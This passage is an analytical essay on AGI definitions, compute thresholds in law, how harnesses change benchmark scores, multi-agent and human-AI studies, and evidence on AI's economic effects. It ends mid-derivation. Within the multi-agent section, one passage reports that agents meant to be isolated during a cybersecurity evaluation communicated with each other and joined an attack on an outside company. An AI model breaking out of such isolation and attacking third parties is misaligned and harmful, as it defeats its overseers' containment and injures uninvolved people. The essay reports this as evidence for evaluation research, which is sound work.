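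| | AGI clause, October 2025 | OpenAI's Critical threshold | EU systemic-risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI | The EU's legislators |
| Who benefits | OpenAI from "yes", Microsoft from "no" | OpenAI mostly from "no", though "yes" advertises the model's strength | Providers mostly from "no" |
| Who certifies | OpenAI declares, the panel verifies | OpenAI | The provider notifies, and the Commission can designate |
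| Outside check | The expert panel | Nobody outside has to agree | The provider can contest a decision, in court if necessary |
| Who can revise it | The two companies, in private | OpenAI | The Commission for the numbers, legislators for the rest |

Aguilera Briones tests the strong claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He groups definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement. He finds that the claim holds only under the family based on performance at a chosen set of tasks, and not under Google DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities or Chollet's efficiency of learning. Under the economic family, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI is replacing workers. A sixth position, that AGI is too empty a term to measure, yields no verdict.

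The family of definitions that the claim met also had the worst ratings, since whoever makes the claim can choose both the tasks and the people for comparison. This is a useful warning about announcements of AGI, but it is weak evidence that the framework works. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions, did all the scoring and ran the demonstration himself, and he acknowledges that other people would need to repeat it. He also wrote the performance definition himself as a typical example of how people talk, rather than taking it from a particular author. A claim about "many" tasks was also likely to fail definitions that require nearly all of them. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the private ARC puzzles he cites, so the verdicts on Astra might differ.

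His larger proposal is *definitional sovereignty*, a country's ability to contest, certify and revise the categories it uses to govern technology. Suppose a country without large AI companies bans hospitals from using any model that OpenAI rates as Critical. If OpenAI later narrows its definition of Critical, the ban covers fewer models, even though parliament has changed nothing. A country can have this problem even if it stores all its data at home and builds its own data centres.

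Aguilera Briones thinks a country can adopt a foreign definition instead of inventing its own if it can check the standard, take part in changing it, certify results locally and abandon it when necessary. A ministry or national technology company put in charge of the definition may have interests of its own, so he thinks workers, researchers and the people an AI affects must be able to challenge the definition, and courts must be able to review it. These conditions are demanding, and a small country may get most of the benefit much more simply by copying a definition into its law as it stands on a particular date, so that later changes abroad have no effect until parliament adopts them.

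### One model, three tests

Suppose a small company trains a model called Sandpiper, with 500 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens. The training takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations. The company earned $200 million last year and expects at most $3 billion in total profit from the model.

| Test | What matters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
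| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Not a frontier model |
| Reported OpenAI-Microsoft criterion | Able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Not AGI |

The three results don't contradict each other, because each test determines something different. A headline saying that Europe considers Sandpiper a systemic risk while California doesn't consider it advanced would be nearly accurate, but it would mislead readers by suggesting that the results conflict.

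The company then trains Sandpiper further, using another 8 × 10^25 operations. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, so Sandpiper becomes a frontier model under California's law. The company has to publish information about it but avoids the heaviest duties because its revenue is below $500 million. Then a technology giant with a billion customers buys the company. The model itself doesn't change, but the heaviest duties now apply because the giant's revenue counts under the law. Sandpiper may even become AGI under the profit criterion, since its new owner could sell it to many more people.

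Finally, suppose it turns out that Sandpiper can break into well-defended power stations by itself. None of the three tests measures this directly. The Commission could take it into account, and the developer might have to report an incident, but only a threshold like OpenAI's Critical would make the ability itself trigger a response. Sandpiper's developer isn't OpenAI, though, and before the purchase California law didn't require it to publish thresholds of its own.

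### When a proxy goes stale

Legislators set thresholds in computing operations because they can't measure danger directly. Such a proxy is useful only while it tracks danger closely. The American export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s are a discouraging precedent, because their threshold kept going out of date.

Computing power already tracks capability less closely than it once did. Better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, and the small model then needs far fewer operations to learn what the large one learned. A trained model can also do better if it spends longer on each problem or if someone improves its harness. A law that counts training operations would treat Astra the same with either of its two harnesses, even though its ARC-AGI-3 scores with them were very different.

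Defenders of the proxy reply that it has practical advantages no test of intelligence can match. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, so it knows which rules will apply before spending the money. An inspector can check the figure against records of chips and electricity, and two inspectors should get nearly the same answer, whatever they think intelligence is. The AGI clause never had these advantages, and the companies eventually had to negotiate it away.

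Lawmakers also expect definitions to need revision. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new Act, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* explains the need for revision with the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which regulators know too little early in a technology's life to write good rules, but by the time they know enough, the technology is much harder to change. If officials can revise a threshold, they can set it early and correct it later.

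How well revising a threshold works depends on how the proxy has failed. The export threshold became too low because ordinary computers grew fast enough to cross it, and raising it fixed that, at least for a while. The more serious problem for AI is that models *below* the threshold may become dangerous. If regulators lower the threshold to catch them, they also catch a growing number of harmless models, and no single number separates the two groups. The EU's power to designate individual models is more useful here than its power to change the threshold, because the Commission can respond to evidence about one small model without putting new duties on many others.

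The objection is therefore decisive against using computing power to define dangerous AI, but much weaker against using it to decide whose models need testing first. Regulators can require developers to test models above a computing threshold, then use the results to determine what safeguards are needed. A dangerous small model could still go untested, so regulators also need incident reports and outside researchers who are free to examine models below the threshold.

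## Does capability belong to the model or to what surrounds it?

People who say that GPT-6 Astra is or isn't AGI leave out the harness it runs in, as do laws that count training operations. This makes sense only if a model can do much the same things whatever surrounds it, which people who favour system-level definitions doubt. They consider a threshold for "the model" incomplete until it specifies the harness, the agents or people the model works with, and what they permit it to do. Defenders of the threshold can reply that a stronger model does better in every arrangement, so its score is still worth knowing.

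Both sides could be right. Suppose an AGI test has a pass mark of 70, and a laboratory gives it to two models, Ash and Birch, each in both a plain harness and a richer one.

| | Plain harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | 75 |
| Birch | 60 | 95 |

Birch leads by 20 points in both harnesses, so a company choosing between the models could use the scores from either one. But both models miss the AGI threshold in the plain harness and pass it in the rich one, so whether Birch is AGI depends on the harness. If Ash had scored 98 in the rich harness, the ranking would have depended on the harness too. A harness that helps every model equally affects only which models pass the threshold, while one that helps some models more than others can also change their ranking.

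### Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, co-founded ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

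The main difference between the harnesses is what information Astra keeps from one request to the next. The Standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model writes, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these preserve its private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compress the conversation when it gets long.

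The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much Astra reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort the gap is 36 points. Even with no reasoning in the adapter, Astra beat its own best Standard score by 34 points, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences within the right-hand column may mean nothing, but the gap between the columns is too large and consistent to dismiss for that reason.

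With the adapter, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens and finished more than three times as fast on the games it solved with both harnesses. In the Standard harness, it had probably spent much of its effort repeating reasoning it had already done.

OpenAI had made this argument in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but its explanation is plausible. The official harness removed earlier reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to use and keeps available to them in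 ChatGPT.

The harness nearly tripled Sol's score on these games, but both scores were below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

#### Why ARC Prize keeps the lower score

ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that standardised settings keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so differences in score are more likely to come from the models. ARC Prize now publishes both results for Astra, but uses the Standard one to compare companies' models. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra only partly did.

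A shared harness can favor some models over others. If one company trains its model to write careful notes and another trains its model to rely on private reasoning, a harness that removes the reasoning hurts the second model more. Still, results from a shared harness with known drawbacks are easier to interpret than results from a different harness for each company.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is more misleading than using either harness for both models. The Next Web found that the most repeated comparison after Astra's launch was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and admitted that it had published this comparison too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That large improvement with the harness held constant is the best evidence in this episode that the model matters.

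ARC Prize doesn't regard even a score of 99.9% as proof of AGI, and it said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't be. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. Astra did learn these games efficiently. At maximum effort with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence about one kind of learning, but showing that a system meets ARC Prize's definition would require evidence about many others.

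### Testing the whole system

In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, partly because outsiders seldom know its inner workings. They also argue that the parts may not separate cleanly. They add that the human brain consists of interacting modules too, and nobody thinks a person's intelligence belongs to only one of them.

Burnell and colleagues note the objection that a calculator doesn't make its owner more intelligent, and they concede that tools can change what a test measures. For example, a question about a medieval battle tests a system's memory if it can't search the internet, but its search skills if it can. They would decide test by test which tools to allow, and give the human participants the same ones.

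Their rule about equal tools helps interpret Astra's results. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together. This is a fair use of the calculator objection, but the objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, because the human players remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next. The adapter therefore seems fairer than the Standard harness for comparing Astra with people, even though the Standard harness is better for comparing Astra with competing models.

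### What happens when only the harness changes

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three other models a file that recorded every action and its result. The models could search this file with programs they wrote. Each model already had ordinary coding tools and could keep notes. The file raised their scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 15.7 to 21 percentage points.

The file alone did not improve the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which averaged 24% without the file and 23% when it could only read it. Adding a text search brought the score to 27%, and letting the model write Python programs brought it to 38%. With the complete set of tools, the model scored 41%. The harness supplied the file, but the model had to be able to write a program that found the useful parts, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to either alone.

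A good enough harness can even hide the difference between models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's Opus 5 an official score of 30.16%, less than half of Astra's in the Standard harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 with a harness based on PRO-LONG. This is a vendor's own claim, apparently about the public games rather than those ARC Prize uses for official scores. If it's right, Astra and Opus 5 may look equal with good tools only because the games have become too easy to show a difference between them.

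Similar effects appear outside puzzle games. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four harnesses on simulated customer-service jobs for a shop. GPT-4o completed 67% of the jobs in its best harness and 40% in its worst. Anthropic's newer Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 73% to 53%, so GPT-4o in its best harness beat Sonnet in its worst. Each model attempted only 15 jobs per harness, so GPT-4o's range amounts to four jobs and might be smaller in a larger test.

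#### Five models in five harnesses

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, come closest to the experiment that the dispute needs. They ran every one of five models in every one of five harnesses, on 107 medical and hospital-administration tasks, and repeated everything three times. Because the design has no gaps, they could divide the variation in average scores into four parts:

- 58% came from the model;
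- 12% came from the harness, meaning that some harnesses did better across all the models;
- 12% came from the combination, because some harnesses suited particular models;
- 18% came from differences between repeated runs.

The model therefore mattered most, but the harness and its combination with the model together accounted for about a quarter on average across four kinds of task. In questions about long patient histories, they accounted for 40%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 36% of those questions correctly in one harness and 80% in another.

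Much of the difference came from whether the system delivered an answer. Wang and colleagues compared harnesses on medical calculations and patient histories, using only the questions that every harness had answered. In eight of ten comparisons, the scores then differed by no more than 6 percentage points, while the proportion of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. One harness often reached the one-hour time limit before the model had submitted anything. A hospital couldn't ignore those failures, although someone who wants to know what the model understands might reasonably do so.

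They also built a harness whose features they could switch off individually. On web browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 18% of the time with a planning tool that kept the model's remaining steps in view, and almost never without it. Another model, Qwen3.6, did equally well with or without the tool. So a developer can't measure a planning tool's benefit on one model and add it to every other model's score.

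All five models were fairly small and had openly available weights, so the percentages may not apply to Astra or the latest Claude. The percentages also depend on which models the researchers chose. For the patient histories, changing the harness caused 0.64 times as much variation as changing the model when the researchers used all five models, but 1.45 times as much when they used only three. If a study compares nearly equal models, the harness will seem to explain almost all the variation.

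#### Rankings of models and rankings of systems

Most public leaderboards are much patchier than this experiment. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out what such leaderboards can still establish. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1, and estimates how far a ranking reflects differences that would persist with other tasks and harnesses of the same kind. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, it is:

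reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is how much the models differ on average across tasks and harnesses. T is how much these differences change from task to task, and H is how much they change from harness to harness. E is the remaining variation, t is the number of tasks, and h is the number of harnesses.

Suppose M and H are both 4, T is 20 and E is 60. With 100 tasks and two harnesses, the reliability is 4 / (4 + 0.2 + 2 + 0.3), or about 0.62. A million tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because H/h would still be 2. Ten harnesses with the same 100 tasks would raise it to 0.86.

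Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Across nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, each a model with a particular harness, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. The estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses and many model-harness combinations were missing, but the two ranges don't overlap.

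The formula leaves out any benefit that a harness gives to all models equally, since that can't change their order. An AGI threshold has to include that benefit because it requires a system to reach a particular score. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. The claim that a better model usually scores higher is therefore easier to defend than the claim that a model has passed a threshold.

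A harness can matter even when its average effect is small, because it may make one model safer and another more dangerous, and the two effects can cancel out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) varied models, harnesses and benchmarks in more than 60,000 safety tests and found that the type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. It warns against concluding that harnesses are safe, because their effects in particular cases were hard to predict from the average.

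### One agent or several

Adding another agent changes a model's surroundings more than adding a memory file does. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group: agents that worked independently, agents that reported to a coordinator, agents that exchanged messages as equals, and agents that had a coordinator but also messaged each other directly. The study covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, with the same tools and limits on how much text the agents could process.

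A group of agents with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, but every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks based on the game *Minecraft*. This is probably because agents can divide a financial question into revenue, costs and market conditions, while each step in making a *Minecraft* tool depends on the previous one. Splitting up the *Minecraft* tasks saves little, and the messages between agents use up text that a single agent could have used to work on the problem.

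Grouping agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This favours judging the model, because grouping may raise scores on a given test by less as models improve. But people will presumably use better models for harder work, where a single agent may again solve few of the tasks. Because all the arrangements had the same tools, the study is better evidence about coordination than about patchwork AGI, which depends on agents with different skills and access.

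A newer comparison also favoured a single agent over a group, though less convincingly. Fox and colleagues' single agent, using Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 42.4% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A rival design, in which an orchestrator directed four specialised agents with a shared memory, scored 39%. The two designs also differed in their instructions, tools and memory, so the result shows only that Opus 4.6 didn't need a team to reach 42.4%.

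None of these experiments tested for behaviour that nobody had asked for. But METR reports that in July 2026, many OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation communicated with each other and joined in an attack on an outside company. This is evidence that groups of agents can act in ways that tests of single agents don't reveal.

### People working with AI

Researchers have studied people working with AI for longer than they have studied groups of AI agents. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

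In two examples, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. The AI's own score was the same in both cases, so it didn't predict whether the combination would beat it. The result seemed to depend on whether the people knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong.

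Those experiments mostly predate today's AI, so their average result mostly describes older systems. Their comparison is still the right one, but later studies often omit part of it. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. They did not test the AI alone, so the result shows that AI can do some of what a colleague does, but not how much the person working with it contributed.

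In 2025 METR found that 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR then ran a follow-up with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers were probably now faster with AI. It had little confidence in the size of the estimate, partly because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. The developers may also have become better at using AI, so even an exact figure wouldn't have shown how much of the change came from the models.

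In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to connect a model's abilities with the work it would do. They compare an AI to a high jumper. Knowing that she clears two metres predicts her next jump better than knowing that she succeeded in 85% of her attempts, since the bar may have been low. They estimated six AI systems' levels on 18 abilities and asked 410 employees how important each ability was to their work.

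The same method could in principle profile a person and an AI working together. If researchers could predict that joint profile from the two separate ones, a test of the model alone would still be useful for any team. The bird and hotel examples suggest that they would also need to measure how well the person judges the AI's advice, which neither separate profile necessarily includes.

### An experiment that could settle it

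Researchers could answer the question more fully by extending Wang and colleagues' design. They would run several leading models and some weaker ones multiple times in every one of a set of arrangements. The arrangements would use different harnesses, place the model alone or with other agents, include or leave out a skilled person, and grant narrow or broad permissions. The researchers would report how much of the variation in results came from the model, the arrangement and the combination of the two, and how often each model passed the proposed AGI threshold.

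| Result | What it would mean for a threshold |
|---|---|
| Each model passes, or fails, in nearly every arrangement | Naming the model is enough |
| Some arrangements help all the models by similar amounts, and change who passes | The threshold has to specify the arrangement, but model rankings still hold |
| Different arrangements suit different models | Both the threshold and the ranking have to specify the arrangement |

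The count of passes matters because the percentages alone could mislead. The arrangement might explain most of the variation without changing any verdict if all the models were far above the threshold, while even a small effect could change nearly every verdict if they were all close to it.

On current evidence, the first row looks unlikely for a demanding test, since Astra would pass a 90% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and fail with the other. Which of the other two rows applies probably depends on the task. Hardy and colleagues found that model rankings were mostly consistent across harnesses on one scientific benchmark but hardly consistent on a web-browsing benchmark.

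Which arrangement a definition should specify depends on its purpose. A company deciding whether to buy a system should test it in the arrangement its staff will use. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities needs the highest score anyone could get from the model, including with tools and teammates its developer never intended. That is much harder to measure, because nobody can test an arrangement that doesn't exist yet. A laboratory's best result before release is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do, and the model could cross the threshold later without further training.

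## Does crossing a capability threshold predict what happens in society?

People who agree that a particular system, in a particular setup, has passed an AGI test could still disagree about whether offices would have changed two years later. One prediction is that economic change soon follows the new capability. The other is that the speed of change depends on how long it takes to reorganise firms, resolve liability and retrain workers, and that a better model does little to shorten that time.

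The case for the faster prediction is mostly about cost and competition. A firm that can do the same work more cheaply with AI has a reason to adopt it, and its rivals then have to follow. AI is also software, so a better model can reach every customer on the day of its release. Genewein and colleagues add that prices are falling quickly. If the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by three quarters each year, a rate they consider conservative, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They think this would very probably turn the work that AI can already do into a cheap commodity, even if the best models stopped improving.

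Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", expect it to change society slowly. Cheaper computing does not remove the need to retrain a hospital's staff or to settle who is responsible for a missed tumour.

People don't agree that AGI has arrived, so researchers can't measure its effects on society, but they can study kinds of work where AI has improved quickly. Software is the best test case because AI became useful there early, developers leave records of almost everything they do, and few laws or licences restrict who may write code. If improvements in AI capability quickly change any part of the economy, they should change software.

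### Twice as many code changes in ten months

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. He measured productivity by the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request proposes changes to shared code, and a colleague normally reviews them before they are added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

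Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the output of coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. This figure is uncertain because the company didn't assign AI tools at random. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

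The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues could not tell how valuable the extra code was.

Ten months is much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But this company sold AI products, put no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools and had an executive pushing for results, so He and colleagues treat its gains as closer to an upper bound than an average. Even there, output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The developers had the same AI tools in both cases. The gap could be because old code is harder to change safely, or because AI is worse at the older technology that code uses.

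The extra pull requests also had to go through review, and each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company dealt with this mainly by handing review to machines:

| Share of pull requests with... | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality, though slower damage might not show up yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports a similar pattern in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and other large organisations. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of it.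 The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", a label that suggests people running many agents at once, but it was only about 50% for this group before such tools existed. The gap between AI and other pull requests also disappears once the analysis weights contributors, so some of the difference reflects who uses AI most.

Under the slower prediction, human steps like code review should slow things down, but this company reduced the delay within months by reviewing less. It could do this because nobody outside the company required a person to check the code. A hospital that must have a doctor sign every scan report can't clear its backlog this way.

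### From code to finished software

Turning a completed pull request into a product that people use takes more work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked how much of the gain remained at these later stages. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because a developer who seemed not to use AI in the current year might have been using it privately.

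They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Output with AI tools compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

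Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with the *weak-link* hypothesis. Finished software needs both code and human work, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between code and human work, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, neither could replace the other at all.

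A simplified version with a single stage shows why the gain shrinks. Let X be the amount of code, H the human work that follows and Y the finished output, and give code and human work equal weight:

Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If X and H both start at 1, Y is 1. With H fixed, raising X to 2.8 raises Y to about 1.24, and raising X to 1,000 raises Y only to about 1.26. In this example, no amount of extra code can increase finished software by more than 26% unless people also do the later work faster or AI takes over some of it.

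Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people used the new software, looking at four marketplaces that included Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps appeared faster in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

Their figures leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may provide much of the benefit. In a McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI agents. Such software might save a company a lot of money without appearing in an app store.

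The two studies also differ on whether the gains come from better models or more practice. Demirer and colleagues found that among people who started using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect rose sharply once the stronger Opus 4.5 model came out. Early users of autocomplete, whose model didn't change, showed no such rise. This suggests that output responds quickly to model ability. In the other study, He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, but they could not isolate the effect of new models. In their test, a made-up release date seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. A company could settle this by giving a new model to a random half of its experienced users and keeping the rest on the old one for a few months.

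### Adoption and profits

Outside software, most of the evidence comes from surveys of firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Of those who used AI in their own work, 80% said it had made them more productive. But only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

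Profit from AI can grow even when the share of firms reporting a gain stays flat, because a firm whose gain grew tenfold still counts once. However, the share attributing at least 5% of operating profit to AI and calling its impact significant also stayed at about 6%, so there is little sign that large gains are spreading. These figures are respondents' own estimates, and few firms can say exactly how much of their profit came from AI.

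The US Census Bureau has a much larger series on how many firms use AI at all, but its figures from before and after November 2025 aren't directly comparable because the question changed. Until then, the bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. EIG, an American economic research organisation, reports that the share rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November the bureau began asking about use in *any* business function, and the share became 17.3%. Most of that jump presumably came from firms that already used AI for something like advertising or bookkeeping. On the new question, the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

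The figure also depends on whether large firms count for more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Neither percentage measures how much a firm relies on AI. A restaurant that used a chatbot to write one advertisement and an insurer that lets AI agents settle claims both count as users.

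Firms have predicted their adoption of AI fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June was in line with those plans. Managers were much worse at predicting job cuts. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but only about half as many reported a year later that it had. They may have correctly judged what AI would be able to do but overestimated how soon their organisation would act on it.

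### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records avoid this reliance on opinions. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP for millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

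The 19% is relative to employment of young people in the less exposed jobs. If their employment had started at 100 in both kinds of jobs and grown to 110 in the less exposed ones, a 19% gap would put the exposed jobs at about 89. Of the 21-job difference, 11 would be a decline and 10 would be growth that didn't happen.

AI may not be the cause. Google economists blamed interest rates when the first version of the research appeared, according to Fortune (2026). When borrowing becomes expensive, firms can save money without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer graduates, and software firms that depend on outside investment may be affected more than most. The timing gives this explanation some support, since SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November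 of that year.

Interest rates don't easily explain everything, though. In the 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks that affect a whole firm and still found a 13% relative decline. The gap between the two groups of occupations has widened steadily since then, so any other cause would have to keep widening it.

Even if AI is responsible, this result fits both predictions. People who expect fast change can point to a large effect on one group within four years of ChatGPT, while those who expect slow change can point to the experienced workers whose employment hasn't suffered. Payroll records show who has a job, but not which tasks AI took over or whether a manager decided against hiring because of what AI could already do or might do next year.

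### What the AI companies' revenue adds

The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue seems to support the faster prediction, because customers wouldn't keep paying so much more for something that made no difference to them. The company in He and colleagues' study, for example, increased its monthly spending on Claude Code from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. For a customer with 500 developers, the annual bill would rise from about $250,000 to more than $5 million.

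Over the same months, pull requests per developer rose by about 70%, so each one cost more than ten times as much in Claude Code fees. Some of the new spending may have replaced spending on Cursor, a rival tool that the company gave up. An AI company's revenue from a customer can therefore grow twentyfold while the customer's output less than doubles. Revenue shows how much buyers are willing to pay, which may reflect an executive's target or a hope of later benefits as well as benefits they already have.

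The faster prediction could also be right even though customers' reported profits haven't grown. Suppose two rival translation agencies buy the same AI and halve their costs. If each cuts its prices to win business from the other, their clients and the AI company gain, while the agencies' profits may not change. Herrera warns that investment may instead be growing faster than the productivity that is supposed to pay for it. We can't tell which is happening from profits or AI revenue alone, but prices and output in the customers' industries would help.

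### When the world responds to the AI

Both predictions assume that an AI's ability stays the same however long society takes to use it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They argue that people, institutions and other AIs respond to a system once it is in use, so the conditions under which developers tested it no longer hold.

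They start from the *Markov decision process*, a common way to describe a task mathematically. At each step the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The AI's strategy for choosing actions is its policy, π. In the standard description, P stays the same whatever policy the AI follows. Trivedi and colleagues argue that once others can see the policy and adapt to it, the probabilities depend on it:

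P_π(s′|s,a) ≠ P(s′|s,a)

If J is the total reward that the policy can expect, the cost of ignoring this is:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J_train is the reward in the old world, with P, and J_deploy is the reward in the new one, with P_π.

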